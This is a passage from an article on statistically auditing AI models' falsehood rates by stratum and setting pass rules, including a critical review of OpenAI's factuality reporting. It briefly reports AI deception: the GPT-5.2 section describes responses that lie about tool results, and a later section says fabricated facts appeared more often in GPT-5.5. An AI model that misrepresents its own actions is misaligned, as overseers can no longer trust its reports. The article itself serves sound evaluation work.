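| Tuned correction with pooling | 7.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Tuned correction with pooling by benchmark family | 7.2 points | 5.9 points |

The weak predictor was whether one earlier mathematics model had answered the question correctly, and the strong predictor was the share of earlier models that had. With the weak predictor, the full correction made the estimates worse, as it can with a poor grader.

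Pooling towards a common average barely helped on its own. Most of the gain came from moving each estimate towards a value predicted for that type of task from earlier models' results. An audit could similarly pull the estimated falsehood rate for legal responses towards the share of them that a grader flags. This is more sensible than pulling it towards the rate for casual chat, but it would bias the estimate downward if the grader is lenient on law.

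Kawano and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. This figure is an average over all 34 types, so it could stay at 94% even if the interval for one type missed the true accuracy in every sample. An auditor can use pooled estimates to compare many similar subdomains, but should judge a high-stakes stratum by its own labels. If an audit reports only pooled rates, a reviewer should ask for the raw counts.

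### A field estimate from Korean finance

All these methods require a random sample from each stratum. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens without one, using conversations in which people had rated the models' responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction without adjusting for the difference. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the intervals missed the true average far more often than they should have. Correcting the estimate with a grader does not solve this problem, because the grader's errors are measured on the same biased sample.

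Fact-checking only responses that someone has flagged is an extreme case. Cho and colleagues report a field test of a financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as errors, a broad category that included outdated source documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 responses.

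This is a stratified estimate with two strata, one of which has no labels:

(960/2,265) × 51.6% + (1,305/2,265) × 0% = 21.9%

The 0% is an assumption that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 responses they did not flag. If 5% of those responses contained one, the overall rate would be 24.8%, and if 10% did, it would be 27.6%. Such misses are plausible because an invented detail in a fluent answer is easy to overlook.

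The estimate also assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of all those flagged. If they were a random sample, sampling error would add a margin of only about 1.5 points. If the experts inspected the most suspicious cases first, the rate among the other 526 would be lower. Even if none of those contained a hallucination, the overall rate would be 9.9%.

The 21.9% also differs from a falsehood rate. The 224 hallucinations include 11 unjustified refusals and 21 irrelevant answers, neither of which need contain a false statement. Another 147 made unsupported claims or answered without the necessary evidence, and some of these may have been true. Only 45 contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation. Scaled up in the same way, they are 4.4% of all responses. On the other hand, an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated interest rate is false but would not count as a hallucination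 here.

A random check of the unflagged responses would have replaced the assumed 0% with a measurement. If experts had inspected 299 of them and found no hallucinations, the 95% upper bound for that group would have been 1%, or 13 responses, which would add at most 0.6 percentage points to the estimate.

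## Reporting stratum rates and setting pass rules

An audit should let readers find the falsehood rate for the kind of question they care about, see how uncertain it is, and recalculate the aggregate. A table with one row per stratum is enough for this. The table below shows the example assistant's results after 400 labels per stratum. Each stratum's rate has a Wilson interval, and the aggregate's interval combines these using the formula given earlier.

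| Stratum | Contents | Weight | Labels | Falsehoods found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Everything outside the other four strata | 80% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Current events | News and recent public affairs | 10% | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Medicine | Symptoms, treatments, doses and general wellness | 5% | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Finance | Saving, borrowing, investing and insurance | 4% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 2.5% to 6.4% |
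| Law | Rights, duties and legal procedures, including tax law | 1% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 11.8% to 18.8% |
| All queries | | 100% | 2,000 | 114 | 1.31% | 1.0% to 2.4% |

Law clearly has the highest falsehood rate, since its interval lies above all the others. The order of medicine and finance is less certain, because their measured rates differ by 2 points and the standard error of that difference is 1.5 points. Ranking the five strata without intervals would therefore imply more certainty than the labels can support.

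Notes under the table should state the unit, the definition of a falsehood, the dates of the sampled queries, the exact model version, whether the model could search the web, and who or what judged the responses. If an automated grader judged them, the notes should also give its error in each stratum.

The report should also give the share of responses in each stratum that decline to answer. An assistant that refuses nine legal questions out of ten and gets the tenth wrong has a falsehood rate of 10%, although every legal answer it gives is false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The newer model's error rate was lower because it declined about half the questions.

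### What counts as a pass

A pass rule has to specify both a limit, such as 5%, and how to treat sampling error. The example assistant's measured rate in finance is 4%, with an interval of 2.5% to 6.4%. It passes if only the measured rate has to be below 5%, or if the auditor fails only systems whose whole interval lies above 5%. It fails if the developer has to show that the true rate is below 5%, because the interval extends above that limit.

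If a system fails only when its whole confidence interval is above the limit, a small sample makes it easier for a bad system to pass. For example, if the auditor checked 20 legal responses and found three falsehoods, the measured rate would be 15%, but the exact interval would start at 3.2%, so the system would pass a 5% limit for law. Comparing the measured rate with the limit is better, but a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit would still pass about half the time.

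For a high-stakes stratum, the developer should have to show that the rate is below the limit. The usual test is whether a one-sided 95% upper bound falls below the limit. The true rate exceeds this bound in at most about 5% of audits. The bound is a little lower than the top of the two-sided interval. For finance it is 5.9%, which is above the limit, so the example assistant would need more labels or fewer falsehoods to pass.

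How the labels are allocated can then determine whether a system passes. The example assistant's aggregate rate of 1.31% is below a 2% limit, but the one-sided upper bound from the table's labels is 2.1%. If the auditor had divided the same 2,000 labels by Neyman's rule and found the same rates, the bound would have been about 1.8%. Equal allocation gives casual chat too few labels to certify the aggregate, but switching to Neyman's rule would leave too few labels in law to certify that domain.

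### Four pass rules

Suppose a buyer is choosing between the example assistant and a "steady assistant" with a falsehood rate of 2.5% in every stratum. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the two assistants' true rates.

| Rule | Example assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate no higher than 2% | Passes (1.31%) | Fails (2.5%) |
| Every stratum no higher than 5% | Fails in medicine and law | Passes |
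| Stricter limits where stakes are higher | Fails in medicine, finance and law | Fails in medicine, finance and law |
| Lowest rate in the worst stratum wins | 15% | 2.5%, so it wins |

The example assistant does better under the aggregate rule because it states fewer falsehoods overall, at 1,310 per 100,000 responses compared with 2,500 for the steady assistant. But the steady assistant's extra falsehoods are all in casual chat, where it states 1,600 more. It states 410 fewer in the other four strata combined. The steady assistant is therefore less harmful if a falsehood in those four strata is, on average, more than 3.9 times as bad as one in casual chat.

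A single limit for every stratum catches the problem in law, and nobody has to agree on how bad each kind of falsehood is. However, it allows as high a rate of falsehoods about drug doses as about film trivia. If the limit is low enough for doses, the auditor has to spend money proving that small talk is almost free of errors.

Limits that depend on the stakes avoid this. One way to set them is to divide a base limit by each stratum's severity score. The table below shows the limits for a base of 10% and the invented scores used earlier. The last two columns give the fewest labels needed to show that a stratum's rate is below its limit if no falsehoods are found, and the cost of those labels at the prices used earlier.

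| Stratum | Limit | Labels needed if none is a falsehood | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 10% | 29 | $116 |
| Current events | 3.3% | 89 | $801 |
| Medicine | 0.5% | 598 | $14,950 |
| Finance | 1% | 299 | $7,475 |
| Law | 1% | 299 | $29,900 |

Nearly all of the $53,242 goes to the three high-stakes strata, and law alone accounts for more than half. The auditor should set the limits before seeing any results, for the same reason as with the severity scores.

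The worst-stratum rule adds nothing as a pass rule, because the worst stratum is below a limit only when every stratum is. It is more useful as a score for comparing systems, because the weights don't affect it and a developer can't improve it by working on casual chat. But the highest measured rate tends to be higher than the highest true rate. If five strata all had a true rate of 3% and the auditor checked 100 responses in each, the highest measured rate would average 5.1%. With twenty such strata, it would average 6.5%. A developer that reports more strata would therefore look worse, so the score is fair only between systems with the same strata and the same number of labels.

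An auditor can combine rules. For a general assistant, the best combination is probably a limit on the overall falsehood rate plus a separate limit for each high-stakes stratum. The overall limit restricts the total number of falsehoods, and the stratum limits protect people who ask rare but consequential questions.

### Requiring every stratum to pass

An auditor who requires every stratum to pass doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. That correction is for cases where each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Here, a system that should fail has at least one stratum whose true rate of falsehoods is above its limit. To pass the audit, it has to pass the test in that stratum, and the chance of this is at most 5%. Adding strata can't raise the chance of passing, whether or not the results in different strata are related.

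Correcting for multiple tests here would require about 50% more labels and make the developer less likely to pass. With a 1% limit on the falsehood rate and no falsehoods allowed in the sample, a test at the 5% significance level takes 299 labels per stratum. Dividing the 5% among five strata would mean testing each at the 1% level, which takes 459 labels.

Good systems already fail this kind of audit too often. Suppose a model states falsehoods in 0.2% of its responses in every stratum, a fifth of the 1% limit. Its chance of giving 299 responses without a falsehood is 0.998²⁹⁹, or 55%, in one stratum, but only 5% in all five.

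With a larger sample, the auditor can allow a few falsehoods and still keep the risk of passing a bad stratum at 5%.

| Labels per stratum | Falsehoods allowed in each | Chance that a model with a 0.2% rate passes one stratum | Chance that it passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 25% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 69% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 90% |

The last plan needs 5,245 labels instead of 1,495. The auditor could use fewer labels by testing only medicine, finance and law separately. With 299 labels in each, the model would pass all three 17% of the time, and with 1,049 it would pass 94% of the time. As before, the auditor has to choose the plan before labeling begins.

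Repeated audits also give a bad stratum more chances to pass. A stratum with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single audit, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate audits. A reviewer should ask how many versions or samples the developer tested before the one in the report.

If each stratum that passes gets its own certificate, the developer may advertise each one as a separate claim. When all five strata are exactly at their limits, there is a 23% chance that at least one wrongly gets a certificate. An auditor who wants to keep that chance at 5% needs stricter tests.

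### Flagging bad strata

To find the strata that need work, an auditor can reverse the test and flag a stratum only if the labels show that its rate is above the limit. With this test, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of strata. If every stratum is exactly at its limit, five independent tests at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Testing each at the 1% level reduces this to about 5%.

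Stricter tests also miss more real problems. With a 3% limit and 400 labels, a 5% test flags a stratum with 19 or more falsehoods, and a 1% test flags one with 22 or more. Medicine has a true rate of 6%, twice the limit. The 5% test would flag it 88% of the time, and the 1% test only 69%.

In a high-stakes stratum, missing a real problem is usually worse than a false alarm, which means some extra checking for the developer. The auditor can therefore use the more sensitive test and check each flagged stratum with a new sample. The stricter test makes more sense when a flag has immediate consequences, such as a fine or a public warning.

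### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has published factuality results with several models since August 2025. The prompts used to test the models have changed, which affects what a reader can learn from the results about medicine, law and finance.

| Release | Prompts | Medicine, law and finance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Not shown separately |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Law and finance shown separately, without medicine |
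| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | High-stakes prompts, and prompts from user feedback | One combined result |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged | Not shown separately |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Prompts heavy in facts, flagged conversations, and difficult high-stakes prompts | One combined result |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged | Not shown separately |

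### GPT-5: an overall rate

GPT-5's results are close to a traffic-weighted aggregate. The OpenAI chart cited earlier for gpt-5-thinking and o3 also shows that gpt-5-main made errors in 9.6% of its claims, and that 11.6% of its responses had a major error. For GPT-4o, the model it replaced, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. The card's text gives the reductions as 26% and 44%, which match the chart.

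GPT-5 in ChatGPT sent each query to one of several models, and OpenAI describes the fast one, gpt-5-main, as answering most questions. Major errors appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, but this is therefore weak evidence of how often a typical user received one. If 80% of queries went to gpt-5-main and both models kept their measured rates, 10.2% of responses would have had a major error. The real figure depends on how the system divided the queries, and it probably sent the harder ones to gpt-5-thinking.

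These figures don't rule out a very high error rate in a small domain. If a subject made up less than 4.8% of the prompts, every gpt-5-thinking response on it could have contained a major error.

The automated grader adds some uncertainty. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found on inspection that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the checkers. Since the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong in the chart, a 25% disagreement rate is surprisingly high. Either the checked claims were harder than usual or the checkers objected to many claims the grader accepted. A reviewer should ask how OpenAI chose those claims and how often the checkers and the grader agreed on medical and legal ones.

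Error rates also varied with the choice of prompts. With web access, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims on prompts like those in ChatGPT, but in only 0.7% to 1.0% on three public tests of biographies and general topics, which OpenAI charts separately. The grading method also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Quoting only the public tests would make the model look several times as reliable as it was on ordinary questions.

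### GPT-5.2: five domains

OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 comes closest to a stratified report. It gives hallucination rates for five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With web access, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was below 1% in all five. This is good evidence that the model did not have a very high error rate on typical legal or financial questions.

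The "below 1%" rate for the five domains is probably a share of claims. Lyubimova's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports the card's overall results as errors in 0.8% of claims and a major error in 5.8% of responses. If the rate were a share of responses, prompts outside the five domains would need a rate above 5.8% to produce that overall result. That is possible, but a difference in units is the simpler explanation.

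Press coverage made the units harder to follow. The Mashable article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) gives the model's "hallucination rate" as 10.9%, or 5.8% with web access. The 5.8% figure matches the share of responses with a major error. A reader who saw it next to the rates below 1% could easily conclude that the two sources disagreed.

A rate below 1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts were tested. No errors in 50 independent claims would count as "below 1%", although the 95% upper bound would be about 6%. The text of the card doesn't give the number of prompts in each domain. Since a classifier chose the prompts, a reviewer would also need to know how many of the "legal" ones were about law.

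The five domains don't include medicine, which OpenAI tested with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a grader scores each response against criteria written for that conversation. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63%, about the same as GPT-5.1 Thinking. A response can lose points for leaving out advice or failing to ask a necessary question, so this score doesn't mean that 37% of the answers were false. There is no way to convert it into a falsehood rate, so it doesn't belong in the same table as the rate for law.

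The card's "deception rate" of 1.6% in real traffic covers cases where a response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. It includes fabricated facts, but would not count a falsehood that the model stated in good faith.

The two cards also give very different results for GPT-5 itself.

| GPT-5 Thinking, with web access | August 2025 card | December 2025 card |
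|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The claim-level rate fell by three-quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI notes that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly, but these differences are large, so the prompts or the grading probably changed as well. Comparing August's 4.8% for GPT-5 with December's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 would make the newer model look worse, but within the December card it did better than the older model, at 5.8% compared with 7.3%.

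On an outside test, however, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it scored −4 on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience index, down from 2 for GPT-5.1. Both results can be correct, since the index uses difficult questions without web access, while OpenAI's prompts resemble ordinary use.

### GPT-5.3 Instant: a reduction without a level

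OpenAI announced relative reductions in hallucinations for GPT-5.3 Instant. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports reductions of 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it in high-stakes domains, including medicine, finance and law.

The new model did better than the old one on OpenAI's test, but these numbers don't include either model's error rate. A reduction of 26.8% could be a fall from 30% to 22% or from 1% to 0.73%. A model with a 22% error rate would be unsafe to rely on for legal advice, while one with a 0.73% error rate might pass a strict audit.

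OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content and health but has no section on hallucinations. The model scored slightly lower on HealthBench than the previous model, at 54.1% compared with 55.4%. It did 10.1% worse on criteria for handling emergencies, especially on when to ask for more information before sending someone to get care. A model can state fewer falsehoods in high-stakes domains and still give worse medical advice in some situations.

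### GPT-5.5 Instant: medicine, law and finance combined

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: ordinary fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grader measured the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error. OpenAI states that these rates do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

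The best-known result is that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts. The reduction on flagged conversations was 37.3%, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Having a separate high-stakes set is an improvement on a single overall rate, because low error rates in casual chat can no longer mask high ones in the high-stakes domains. But a low rate in one high-stakes domain can still mask a high rate in another.

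The example assistant's "professional advice" stratum, which combines medical, legal and financial prompts, has a falsehood rate of 6.1%. Suppose the developer cuts the medical rate from 6% to 1% and the financial rate from 4% to 2.25%, but leaves the legal rate at 15%. The combined rate falls to 2.9%, a reduction of 52.5%. The developer could truthfully announce this reduction even though people with legal questions would be no better off. With equal numbers of prompts from each domain, a 52.5% reduction would be impossible unless the legal rate also fell, so a reviewer should ask what share of the prompts comes from each domain.

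A count of false claims can also fall because answers get shorter. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model uses about 30% fewer words per response. If the 52.5% reduction is in the number of false claims, and the model made 30% fewer claims, the share of claims that were false fell by only 32%. However, the model's answers on HealthBench were 11% longer than its predecessor's, so its answers to high-stakes prompts may not have become shorter. The share of claims with an error, which the card also measures, is the better figure to quote.

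OpenAI calls the improvements in factuality "significant" without describing a statistical test. Elsewhere in the card, it tests changes in disallowed content with an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts and uses only the prompts where their results differ. The same test would suit factuality. Suppose two assistants answer the same 400 legal questions, and the new one corrects 35 of the old one's falsehoods but introduces 15 of its own. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated samples, with 60 falsehoods from the old assistant and 40 from the new, would raise that figure to about 3% and so understate the evidence for a difference.

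### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: flagged conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports factuality only on flagged conversations. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, so a user who needs the whole answer to be right would have noticed almost no improvement. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

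The 23% is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these prompts, since a 23% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. A rate that low is plausible for a set of known failures, but OpenAI may instead have meant that errors were 23% less common. The absolute rates for both models would resolve the ambiguity.

OpenAI also measured how often GPT-6 Astra repeated the specific error a user had flagged. Astra did so less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at its fastest settings. This measure helps check whether old mistakes have gone away, but neither it nor the overall error rate on flagged conversations shows how often Astra is wrong about law or medicine in ordinary use.

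Flagged conversations can also favour a new model. Two models may be equally reliable overall but fail on different questions, so a set drawn from one model's failures will make the other look better. This bias matters most if many of the flagged answers came from the model used for comparison. Flags also miss errors that users don't notice, which may be especially common in law and medicine, where many users cannot judge the answer.

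### Why OpenAI uses difficult prompts

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI says it uses difficult prompt sets to test factuality in difficult domains and to provide a sensitive signal for research over time. It chose the high-stakes set because correct answers to those prompts are particularly important to users. The flagged conversations focus on cases where factual errors had harmed users' experience.

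As models improve, ordinary prompts produce too few errors to guide development at a reasonable cost. Suppose a new model halves the error rate, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Each model has to answer about 4,700 prompts if the old rate was 1%, but only about 80 if it was 40%.

A developer that uses difficult prompts for research can still publish rates for ordinary use. OpenAI did so for factual errors in December 2025 and for disallowed content in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. To measure disallowed content, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and used automated labels to estimate the rate of each kind of violation. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of responses might violate its harassment policy before other safeguards are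 applied. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI also used representative prompts to look for deceptive behaviour, including fabricated facts. The results suggested that these were more common with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives, and planned to investigate.

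The same procedure could produce falsehood rates by domain if a factuality grader replaced the policy labels. If OpenAI added medicine to the five domains from December and published each domain's weight, number of responses and interval, an outside reviewer could apply any of the four pass rules to its models.
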